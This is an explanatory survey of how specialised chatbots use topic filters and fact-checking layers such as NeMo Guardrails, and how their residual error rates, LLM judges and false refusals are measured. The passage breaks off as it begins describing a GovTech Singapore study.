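# Topic filters and fact-checking layers in specialised chatbots: how they are tested and what errors remain

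## What are topic filters and fact-checking layers, and which errors can each stop?

A specialised chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), and its operator restricts it to one subject, such as cancer, university rules or a government service. The LLM can discuss almost anything and sometimes produces fluent but false statements, so operators often add two safeguards. A topic filter, or topical guardrail, is a rule, instruction or classifier that makes the chatbot decline questions outside its subject. A fact-checking layer compares a drafted answer with documents and then passes, edits or blocks the draft. Within that layer, a model called the verifier judges whether the documents support a statement.

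*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) broadly defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. Topic filters and fact-checking layers both fit this definition. The paper leaves accuracy off its list of things a guardrail should secure, because accuracy is arguably a matter for the model itself. Fact-checking layers do not fit neatly into that division, since operators install them in the hope of fewer false answers.

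### One question from start to finish

A hypothetical campus assistant has a university's administrative pages as its approved sources. A student asks it for the last day to withdraw from a course this term. The topic filter classifies the message as in scope and lets it through.

The campus assistant next searches its documents. It could use the pipeline that Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, which is of a kind now common in industry. Beforehand, software splits the documents into short passages ("chunks") and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a student asks a question, the system embeds it too, fetches the nearest passages, and has a second model reorder them by relevance. The language model then uses the best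 few passages to answer the question. The whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Suppose the search returns a passage from the academic calendar that lists the withdrawal deadlines as 14 November for full-term courses and 10 October for half-term courses. The model drafts a reply that gives the deadline as 14 November and adds that the university will refund the tuition. The verifier compares the draft with the passage and finds support for the date but not for the refund. Depending on how the operator has configured it, the layer deletes the refund claim, has the model rewrite the answer, or blocks the answer and sends a refusal.

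Now the same student asks how many ibuprofen tablets are safe to take in a day. If the topic filter works, it returns a stock refusal before any search or drafting. If it fails, the search returns the closest matching passages, perhaps the opening hours of the campus health centre, and the model may fill the gap with a dose from its training. The fact-checking layer can still stop this answer. The passages contain no dose, so the verifier should reject the draft even if the dose is correct.

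### Groundedness and factual accuracy

That last point follows because a verifier measures groundedness, which is whether the supplied documents support a statement, rather than factual accuracy, which is whether the statement is true. The two usually go together, but either can occur alone. If the assistant adds that withdrawing may affect a student visa, the remark could well be true even though nothing in the calendar supports it. If the calendar page dates from last year, "14 November" is grounded but may be false.

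*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, distinguishes grounding tests, which measure accuracy relative to a given text, from tests of the knowledge stored in a model's weights (its "parametric" knowledge). *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used grounding to judge factuality, counting a claim as factual when a Wikipedia page supported it. The paper acknowledges that a model can produce a correct claim that the page lacks, and that the software judging support sometimes rejected claims the page did contain, mostly vague ones or ones that took some reasoning to confirm. A fact-checking layer can make both errors, each of which deprives the user of a correct statement.

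### A working example: NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, includes both topic filters and fact-checking layers. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues introduced it in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), and NVIDIA still maintains it. Its *Release Notes* had reached version 0.24.1 by November 2026. The toolkit sits between the application and the language model and runs a series of checks, or "rails". NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists them in order: input rails inspect the user's message, retrieval rails filter retrieved passages, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails control any outside tools, and output rails can allow, edit or block the reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* places topic control among the input rails and fact checking among the output rails.

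In the 2023 design, the developer builds a topical rail by writing sample messages and labelling each with a "canonical form", a short description of its meaning such as "ask about headline numbers". The developer also writes dialogue flows, small scripts in a language named Colang that set what the chatbot does after a message with a given label. When a new message arrives, the toolkit finds the stored samples closest to it in meaning and puts them into a prompt, which the language model uses to write a canonical form for the new message. If that form matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. For example, the developer of the campus assistant could define a form "ask about medication" and follow it with a step that tells the student the assistant cannot answer. The model then words the reply in a final call.

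When a message matches no flow, the language model by default chooses the next step itself, by analogy with the flows the developer wrote, rather than refusing. Rebedea and colleagues present this as flexibility, since a travel assistant with a flow for bus tickets can improvise one for flights. In a topic filter, however, it means that the chatbot may answer questions on a subject the developer never thought of. The three calls also run one after another, which by their estimate makes a reply about three times as slow and as costly as an unguarded one.

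NVIDIA's *Overview* still lists dialog and topical rails, and adds a dedicated classifier. According to NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, the operator writes the boundaries in ordinary prose, such as a ban on information about other companies' products. A model with 8 billion parameters receives these rules with the user's message and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic", so the developer doesn't have to write a separate flow for every forbidden subject. NVIDIA's deployment guide notes that topic control operates only on user input, so it can't catch an out-of-scope answer to an in-scope question.

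The fact-checking rail prompts a language model with the retrieved passages and the draft response. The model answers yes or no to whether the draft is grounded in the evidence and entailed by it, meaning that the draft must be true if the evidence is. In the 2023 tests, two OpenAI models gave the right verdict in about 80% of cases. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the current version converts the verdict into a score between 0 and 1 and refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. If the verifier reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, the score is 0, so the rail refuses to respond. Operators can replace the general-purpose verifier with AlignScore or Patronus Lynx, two models made for the task. The text accompanying the prompt describes a "yes" as meaning that the response is factually correct, although the prompt is only about grounding in the evidence.

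The rail also has to be switched on for each message that needs it. NVIDIA's sample configuration switches it on only in the flow for questions about a particular report, so that small talk goes unchecked. An operator who copied that pattern would have no fact check on off-topic questions that the topic filter missed. For example, a question about ibuprofen that got past the filter would match no flow that switches the rail on, and the chatbot would send the dose unchecked. Switching the rail on for every message closes this gap but adds a model call each time.

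For chatbots that have no documents to check against, the toolkit has a self-consistency rail, called a hallucination rail. It samples several answers to the same question, with the randomness turned up, and has a language model judge whether one of them agrees with the rest. The idea is that a model inventing a fact will tend to invent a different one each time. By default, the current version draws two extra samples, and it can either block the answer or attach a warning. Rebedea and colleagues tested the method on 20 questions with false premises, counting a response as a success only if it deflected the question or flagged a possible error. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 could not deflect the questions unaided, and the rail intercepted 70% of them. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the success rate from 65% to 95%. With 20 questions, each one accounts for five percentage points. Agreement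 is also weak evidence of truth, because a mistake that the model repeats every time will pass.

### Where errors come from

Errors can enter the campus assistant at six points, and the topic filter bears on only one of them.

| Source of error | On the campus assistant | Topic filter | Fact-checking layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope question answered from memory | A drug dose from the model's training | Can stop it | Can stop it, if the check runs |
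| Failed search | The calendar page never reaches the model | No | Can block an invented date, cannot find the real one |
| Statement the sources do not support | The tuition refund | No | Can stop it |
| Omitted exception | No mention of the half-term deadline | No | Seldom |
| Misunderstood question | The deadline for leaving the university altogether | No | Only if the verifier also receives the question |
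| Outdated or mistaken source | Last year's calendar | No | No |

Search failures are common enough to matter. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 questions about the video game Minecraft, all with answers in their document collection. Their standard search returned five passages per question and included the right one 91.0% of the time, so the model did not receive the right passage for roughly one question in eleven.

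Models respond differently in that position. Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions about features that players got only after the collection's cut-off date, including how much protection copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4 points). Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, in its "thinking" mode, answered that no such item existed and gave its protection as 0. Llama 3.3 70B, in a run without any documents, answered 8. A verifier has a good chance of catching an invented number, since no passage contains it. The denial is harder to catch, because the passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and a verifier could wrongly treat that list as proof that copper armour does not exist. In both cases, the verifier has only the passages that the search returned, so it can turn a wrong answer into a refusal but not into a right one unless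 the system searches again.

A fact-checking layer is meant to catch statements that the sources don't support, and by some counts these are a small part of the problem. Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions through their pipeline and had an LLM sort by cause the 832 answers it graded as wrong. Failed searches accounted for 229, misreadings of a passage for 178, and fabricated content for only 34. These figures are rough because the LLM's labels matched human ones just 40.3% of the time. The 34 also excludes fabrications that followed a failed search, which count as search failures, because an error is assigned to the drafting step only when the model had enough of the right passages.

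*Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller sample of 100 failing answers from an assistant for technical documentation. In 53, the assistant got an exact value wrong, such as a command or version number; 24 were incomplete, 19 followed a failed search, and 4 added unsupported statements. But a miscopied version number or a misread passage conflicts with the source as plainly as an invented refund does, so a verifier that compares answers closely with their sources could catch more errors than the counts of outright fabrication suggest.

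Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the answer can still be grounded in the source. The reply "14 November" passes the check but misleads a student on a half-term course. The best measurement comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from some clinical notes and added or altered one in others, then tested whether LLM judges scored each damaged note below the intact version. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content (202 pairs) and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions (293 pairs), where 0.5 is chance. Having the model first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note helped somewhat. The two versions of that method flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of intact notes. A chatbot's answer is supposed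 to omit most of its source, so an important omission is probably harder to detect there than in a clinical note.

NeMo's fact-checking prompt makes this worse because it has slots for the evidence and the draft but none for the user's question. Without the question, the verifier can't judge which omissions matter to the student or notice that the answer addresses something else. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which draws on experts' assessments of answers about scholarly papers, includes "question redirection", where the model answers a related but different question. It also warns that subtle omissions can do as much harm as major ones, because the answer looks complete. If the student meant withdrawing from one course and the assistant gives the deadline for leaving the university, the topic filter can pass the question because it is in scope, and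 the verifier can pass the answer because the evidence supports it.

An error in the source passes both layers. If this year's deadline is 7 November but the chatbot's documents still include last year's page, which gives 14 November, a question about the deadline is in scope and the filter lets it through. The search finds the old page, the model drafts "14 November", and the verifier accepts the answer because the page supports it. Self-consistency sampling would not help, because answers drawn from the same page will agree. If the model had produced the correct date, the verifier would have rejected it. Leung and colleagues left faults in the document collection out of their classification, so their error counts do not show how common this is.

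Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how readily models follow such a page. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the accepted answer had reversed, and gave models a document stating the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly unaided, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. Telling the model to trust the document over its prior knowledge raised the rate of overturned answers from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model (51 questions) and from 30% to 66% for a Llama model (53 questions). Specialised chatbots usually run under a similar instruction.

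Ahmed and colleagues tested remedies that act before the chatbot drafts its answer. With a prompt that stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Dates alone had little effect. Ranking newer documents higher in the search cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push the outdated page to the top.

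## How is the rate of incorrect statements measured?

The operator of a campus chatbot could measure its error rate by collecting 100 answers, having an expert mark the faults, and dividing the number of faults by the number of answers. The operator must first decide what counts as one fault and which answers to include in the total. These choices differ between published studies, so error rates from two papers are seldom comparable without conversion.

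### Statements or whole answers

An evaluator can measure the share of statements that are faulty, or the share of answers that contain at least one faulty statement. The second figure is nearly always higher, often by a lot. RAGTruth is a benchmark in which human annotators marked the passages of AI answers that the source text did not support. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) takes 1,350 RAGTruth answers, written by three models from 2023, and breaks each into concepts and the links between them. The annotators had marked at least one passage in 684 of these answers (51%), but only 7.6% of the concepts and 7.4% of the links are faulty.

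Length accounts for much of the gap. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with three statements has a 6% chance of containing an error and an answer with ten has an 18% chance. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher error rate per answer even if its statements are just as accurate. For the same reason, a fact-checking layer that deletes sentences can seem more effective than it is. Deleting five of the ten statements at random, without checking any of them, would lower the share of answers containing an error from 18% to under 10%.

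### Refusals and the denominator

Suppose the campus assistant receives 100 questions, refuses 40 and answers 6 wrongly. Its error rate is 6% of all questions, but 10% of the 60 it answered. If another assistant answers all 100 and gets 8 wrong, its error rate is 8% by either measure. The campus assistant then looks better per question but worse per answer.

The residual error rate is the per-answer figure measured after every safeguard has acted. It matters most to a student who has just received an answer. But an operator can often lower it by making the assistant refuse more questions, so it means little without the answer rate, which here is 60%. Which questions were refused also matters. If 30 of the 40 refused questions were out of scope, the assistant wrongly turned away at most 10 of its 70 in-scope questions.

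Standard metrics can hide badly handled questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had physicians classify 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant. The assistant handled 884 in-scope questions well and 324 badly. It rightly declined or redirected 44 out-of-scope messages and wrongly engaged with 33. From these counts, they calculated an accuracy of 72.2% and a precision of 96.4%. Precision here is 884 divided by 917 (884 plus 33), so it leaves out all 324 badly handled questions and is not the share of answers that were right.

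The accuracy figure does not measure the rate of incorrect statements either, because the 324 include incomplete answers, needless referrals to emergency services, and questions for which the assistant found no material.

### Omissions and harm

Counting incomplete answers as errors can change the measured error rate more than the choice of model does. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a medical answer incomplete if it omits information that a patient may need to avoid an unsafe decision or a delay in necessary care. They applied this definition to 540 answers from five mostly older models to clinicians' questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Excluding mild omissions, 34% of the answers were incomplete. A study that graded only the statements in each answer would not have counted these omissions.

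Omissions are also harder to grade, because the grader must already know what belongs in the answer, and experts differ on that. It makes sense to report them separately from false statements. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) does this for the British government's assistant, with separate criteria for factual accuracy, completeness and groundedness.

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and sorted its answers into safe, minor concern, potentially harmful and dangerous. The grade depends on what would happen if someone followed the advice, not on its tone. Some evaluators combine such grades into a single weighted score, but the weights are arbitrary, and one answer recommending a lethal dose can count the same as ten vague ones. Reporting the number of answers in each grade avoids this problem.

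### A worked definition: the heart failure audit

Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) state most of these choices in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*. In August 2025 they put 108 heart failure questions written for patients to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, and checked all 432 answers against the 2022 American guideline and related clinical evidence. They counted an answer as faulty if it contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that conflicted with the guideline or established evidence, lacked support, extended a finding to patients it did not apply to, or could mislead a patient.

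The rate is measured per answer. Each chatbot returned a response to every question, so the denominator is 108 for each. Pure omissions are not counted, and the study assessed completeness separately as part of a score for the quality of patient information. The reviewers also graded the severity of each faulty statement as low, moderate or high, but these grades do not affect the rate.

| Chatbot | Web search | Faulty answers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
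|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Off | 6 of 108 | 5.6% | 2.6–11.6% |
| ChatGPT | Off | 8 of 108 | 7.4% | 3.8–13.9% |
| Copilot | On | 10 of 108 | 9.3% | 5.1–16.2% |
| Perplexity | On | 16 of 108 | 14.8% | 9.3–22.7% |

The reviewers rated none of the 40 faulty answers as high severity, a rating reserved for statements that could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. They also counted overgeneralised and unsupported statements as faults. Some of these may be true, so the share of answers containing a false statement could be lower than the table suggests.

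The two chatbots that searched the web did worse, but this is weak evidence about the effect of searching, because they also ran on different models and products. The companies have since updated all four chatbots, so the rates are most useful as an illustration of the method.

### Graders and answer keys

Two reviewers with training in cardiovascular surgery judged each heart failure answer independently, and a senior cardiologist settled the disagreements that discussion could not. Their agreement before discussion, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84. Kappa is the share of cases on which two graders agree, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

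kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100. Two people flagging 10% at random would agree on 82% (both pass 81%, both flag 1%). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Only five of the ten answers flagged by each grader were also flagged by the other.

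If a sample contains no faults, agreement between checkers doesn't show that they can detect them. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that drafts case reports on rare diseases, a clinician and an LLM both passed all 30 outputs they checked for hallucination. This 100% agreement gives no evidence that either would have noticed a hallucination.

Many benchmarks grade answers against an answer key instead of asking an expert, and the key can be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions on the hospital records of 43 patients, with reference answers that software mostly generated from the notes. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited the references for 120 questions and rated 44% correct. Two outside physicians judged a subset of 100 items more harshly, finding 61% to 64% of the references defective. The main cause was that the software systematically misread "history of" heart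 failure as a resolved condition, while doctors use the phrase for a chronic illness that the patient still has.

An answer key with errors can mark correct answers as wrong. In the audit, the tested model answered correctly on 59% of the items where the reference answer was wrong and 46% of those where it was right. The benchmark's keyword-based automatic scorer also made errors. It agreed with the physician on 54% of items (kappa 0.18) and was too strict far more often than too lenient.

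The physicians also disagreed with one another. Stinard and the two outsiders, one a senior doctor and one a resident, graded the same 100 answers, half from a model without access to the records and half from the same model with Stinard's retrieval system. The kappa for each pair of graders was between 0.36 and 0.49. The senior doctors accepted 46 and 39 answers, and the resident accepted 65. The choice of grader therefore affects both the error rate and the study's conclusion. Retrieval raised the share of correct answers by 36 and 30 percentage points according to the senior doctors, but by only 2 according to the resident. Stinard designed both the benchmark and the system, so the outside grades are especially important.

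### Correcting the count of an LLM judge

Expert time is expensive, so many studies now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its count of faulty answers is biased in a predictable way. A judge has a sensitivity, the share of faulty answers that it flags, and a specificity, the share of sound answers that it passes. The answers it flags are therefore a mixture:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

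Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of answers, the true rate of faulty answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 answers, about 93 are faulty, and the judge flags about 75 of them. It also flags about 45 of the 907 sound answers, for a total of 120.

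As Lee and colleagues point out, the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 20% of answers are faulty. Its estimate is too low when the true rate is higher than that and too high when it is lower. Specialised chatbots with working safeguards should have error rates well below 20%, where false alarms outnumber missed errors. Even a flawless chatbot would appear to have an error rate of 5%.

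Sensitivity and specificity are usually estimated from a calibration set that both the judge and human experts have graded. If the specificity of 0.95 in the example was estimated from 100 sound answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. Across that range, the corrected rate goes from about 1% to about 13%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both the test answers and the calibration set. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 calibration answers, however many answers the judge grades afterwards.

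The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J and also measures the judge's quality. As J falls towards zero, the correction becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can also produce a confident but wrong ranking of two models when evaluators calibrate a judge on one system and reuse the figures for another. On biology exam questions, a Mistral judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.

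A fact-checking layer removes the errors that a language model can easily detect, so a similar model used as a judge will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Calibrating the judge on unfiltered answers would then make the layer look more effective than it is. It is safer to have experts grade a sample of answers from each version of the chatbot.

### How well LLM judges match experts

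In recent results, agreement between automated judges and human reviewers ranges from close to almost none. The Mayo Clinic judge is among the best. Collaco and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a detailed decision procedure, worked examples and the approved clinical material, and it matched the physicians' four-way classification in 93.1% of the 1,285 exchanges (kappa 0.85). It flagged 322 of the 357 responses that physicians considered incorrect and passed 878 of the 928 they considered correct. The 50 false alarms and 35 misses nearly offset each other, so the judge's error rate of 28.9% was close to the physicians' 27.8%. The same judge would overstate the error rate of a better assistant, flagging 9.6% of responses if 5% were incorrect. The assistant also runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge may fail to recognise some of its mistakes.

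There is less evidence for policy and law. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a campus policy assistant much like the hypothetical one, built on a small Llama model. Human raters gave its answers an average of 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 as a judge gave 1.44, and agreement between them was low (kappa 0.14). For groundedness, the averages were nearly the same (1.63 and 1.67) and kappa was 0.40. The judge had the retrieved passages, which can show whether an answer is grounded but not whether it is correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, the LLM judge was too strict. It marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers as incorrect, compared with 28.0% for the human raters, often because an answer was right but underspecified.

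A judge that approves nearly everything can still have high overall agreement with physicians. Ren compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a given criterion. A judge that always said "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus in 85.2% of cases, because physicians said "met" most of the time. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it in 88.7% of cases but recognised only 44.6% of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. GPT-5 recognised 81.9% of those but wrongly failed about 30% of the criteria that physicians had marked as met. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose results fell between those of the other two.

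The last column of the table below applies these judges' error rates to a hypothetical set in which exactly 5% of items are faulty.

| Judge and material | Faults flagged | Sound items passed | Error rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, surgical patients' questions (Collaco and colleagues) | 90.2% | 94.6% | 9.6% |
| LLM judge, questions on statutes (*Beyond Case Law*) | 96.8% | 85.0% | 19.1% |
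| gpt-oss-120b, medical criteria (Ren) | 67.9% | 84.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5, medical criteria (Ren) | 81.9% | 70.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, medical criteria (Ren) | 44.6% | 96.3% | 5.7% |

The judge that comes closest to the true rate of incorrect statements misses more than half of the faults. Its estimate is close because its false alarms happen to roughly equal the number of faults it misses, so it would be a poor tool for an operator who wanted to find and fix the faulty answers.

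Even the strongest models differ in how well they work as judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with physicians as judges on five sets of clinical reasoning tasks. No model was best on every set. On one set, scored out of 19 points, physicians agreed with each other on 67% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on 68%, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%. Training a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task raised its agreement with physicians on every set, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting scored examples in the prompt raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others.

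*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models find harmful errors in German letters to cancer patients, a task close to what a fact-checking layer does. Depending on the model and prompt, they found between 13% and 90% of the errors, the widest spread reported here. The model and prompt that found 90% also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, which suggests many false alarms.

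LLM judges are even weaker at assessing omissions and harm. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared an LLM judge with a senior eye specialist on 640 answers and found a kappa of 0.79 for accuracy but 0.44 for completeness. The specialist and a resident also agreed less on completeness (0.57) than on accuracy (0.66). DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judges could separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only 24.6% of cases. *Artificial Authority*, a review of medical uses, finds that judges often match clinicians well on factual support but less well on the severity of harm.

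Adding more judges does not remove the need for experts, because judges who agree can still share a mistake. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial chatbots, three judges were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. But in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), three judges rated 65%, 71% and 98% of the same set of answers as faulty.

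### How many answers are enough?

A chatbot that makes no errors in a test of 20 questions may still be wrong quite often. If its true error rate were 14%, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 20 answers (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049), so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 14%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n answers with no errors, which gives 15% for 20 answers, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

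Comparing two low error rates takes far more answers. To have an 80% chance of telling a chatbot with a 1% error rate from one with 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 2,300 answers from each. Those samples would contain only about 23 and 46 errors. An LLM judge with the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 used earlier would flag 5.75% of the first chatbot's answers and 6.5% of the second's. Telling those rates apart takes about 16,000 answers from each chatbot, assuming the judge's own error rates are known exactly.

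These numbers also hold only if the answers are independent of one another, which is often untrue. The 1,285 Mayo Clinic exchanges came from 112 patients, and one patient's questions tend to concern the same operation and draw on the same documents. Collaco and colleagues did not adjust for this and note that their confidence intervals may be too narrow. Statements within one answer are even more closely related, since a single misread passage can produce several false sentences. As a result, 2,000 statements taken from 100 answers provide much less information than 2,000 independent statements would.

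### Comparing two versions on the same questions

An evaluator comparing two systems needs fewer answers if both are asked the same questions. Some questions are harder than others for every chatbot, and pairing the answers removes that variation from the comparison. The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the questions on which one system failed and the other did not. If the systems were equally good, each should fail on about half of these questions.

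The heart failure audit shows how much a paired test can help. ChatGPT gave 8 faulty answers out of 108 and Perplexity gave 16. An ordinary comparison of these totals gives a p-value of about 0.08, even before adjusting for the six pairs of chatbots that Qin and colleagues compared. Their paired test gives 0.047 after the adjustment. That value is possible only if Perplexity erred on every question where ChatGPT did and on eight more. If the two chatbots were equally likely to err, all eight of these differences would go the same way only as often as eight coin tosses do, so the paired results are much stronger evidence than the totals alone.

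This paired design suits a fact-checking layer because an evaluator can pass the same drafts through the chatbot with the layer on and off. If 12 of 600 drafts are faulty (2%) and the layer stops 6 of them without introducing new errors, the 6-to-0 split gives a p-value of 0.03. The 600 drafts are a quarter of the answers that each side of the unpaired comparison would need. Generating fresh drafts for each condition would mix random variation between runs with the effect of the layer.

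The paired test also has to count correct answers that the layer blocks. A layer that blocked all 600 drafts would remove 12 errors and add none, which looks even better if only errors are counted. Recording each outcome as correct, incorrect or refused would show that it also blocked 588 correct answers.

### Retrieval scores and user ratings

Developers of RAG systems often report how well the search works, for example the share of questions for which the right passage is among the top five results. This helps find faults in the search, but it does not measure whether the answers are correct, because a model can misuse the right passage or answer correctly from memory without it.

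The two measures can differ widely, as they did for MAM-AI. Its search component ranked third of the seven that Ren tested, only a few points behind the best. Yet giving the retrieved passages to the small model that writes the answers did not improve those answers on average, and it made the answers of larger models worse. A better search component or a trained reranker did not change this. A citation under an answer shows only that the search found something. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, about 2% of each RAG system's answers were wrong even though the system had returned sources with them.

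User ratings are also an imperfect measure of incorrect statements. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the patient records of an academic medical centre, where staff could give each response a thumbs up or down. Staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. A thumbs down might mean that the answer was wrong, or only that it was too long or missed the point, and users who do not notice an error have no reason to report it. The staff who left ratings also differed from those who didn't. Resident doctors used the system often but rarely left feedback, while registered nurses were much more likely to leave it.

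## How reliably are out-of-scope questions turned away?

Like an LLM judge, a topic filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can let an out-of-scope question through or refuse one that the chatbot should have answered. On artificial test questions, the best filters avoid both mistakes about 99% of the time. Other filters did much worse in a 2026 test on real users' questions to a bank's chatbot. False refusals also matter more than the usual scores reflect, because most people who use a specialised chatbot ask about its subject.

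### Three ways to build a topic filter

The simplest filter is an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before every conversation. The campus assistant's system prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about the university's rules and to decline everything else with a set sentence. This requires no extra software or model call, but one model has to judge the question's scope, follow the operator's other instructions and write the answer, all at once.

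Models given a long list of instructions often miss some of them. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations between users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had configured with written instructions. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher had required, according to an LLM judge calibrated against human labels. Those steps concerned teaching, so the figure doesn't measure how often topic limits fail, but it is a good reason to test them.

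A similarity threshold filters questions without a language model. The software converts the question into an embedding (a list of numbers) and compares it with the embedding of a text that represents the subject, such as the system prompt or the nearest passage in the documents. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The developer picks a cut-off, and the chatbot refuses any question that scores below it.

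No cut-off sorts every question correctly. *EverydayGPT* (2026) describes a question-answering system that measures distance instead of similarity and refuses any question further than 1.5 from its documents. It refused the legitimate request "Define cross-entropy", at a distance of 1.52, but accepted "Who invented backpropagation?" at 1.48, although the search had found only an unrelated passage. Raising the cut-off would fix the first mistake but let in more questions like the second.

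*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an assistant for railway engineers. Five testers asked the first version 108 questions and reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared when it was not needed. After the developers changed the search method and the system prompt, the testers found that the message worked better.

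The remaining option is a classifier, a separate model that reads the system prompt and the question together and decides whether the question is in scope before the chatbot starts its answer. NVIDIA's topic-control model works this way. The classifier can also be a general-purpose LLM with a short prompt. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes one in public use at the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. GPT-4.1-mini checks each message before the system searches its documents. It accepts greetings and questions about depositing structures or structural biology methods, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. The system prompt separately instructs the answering model to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient, which covers in-scope questions that the documents do not answer and that a topic filter should let through.

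### The GovTech Singapore study

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) compared all three mechanisms on the same questions. The work came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which wanted filters for chatbots that had not yet launched and so had no record of real questions.

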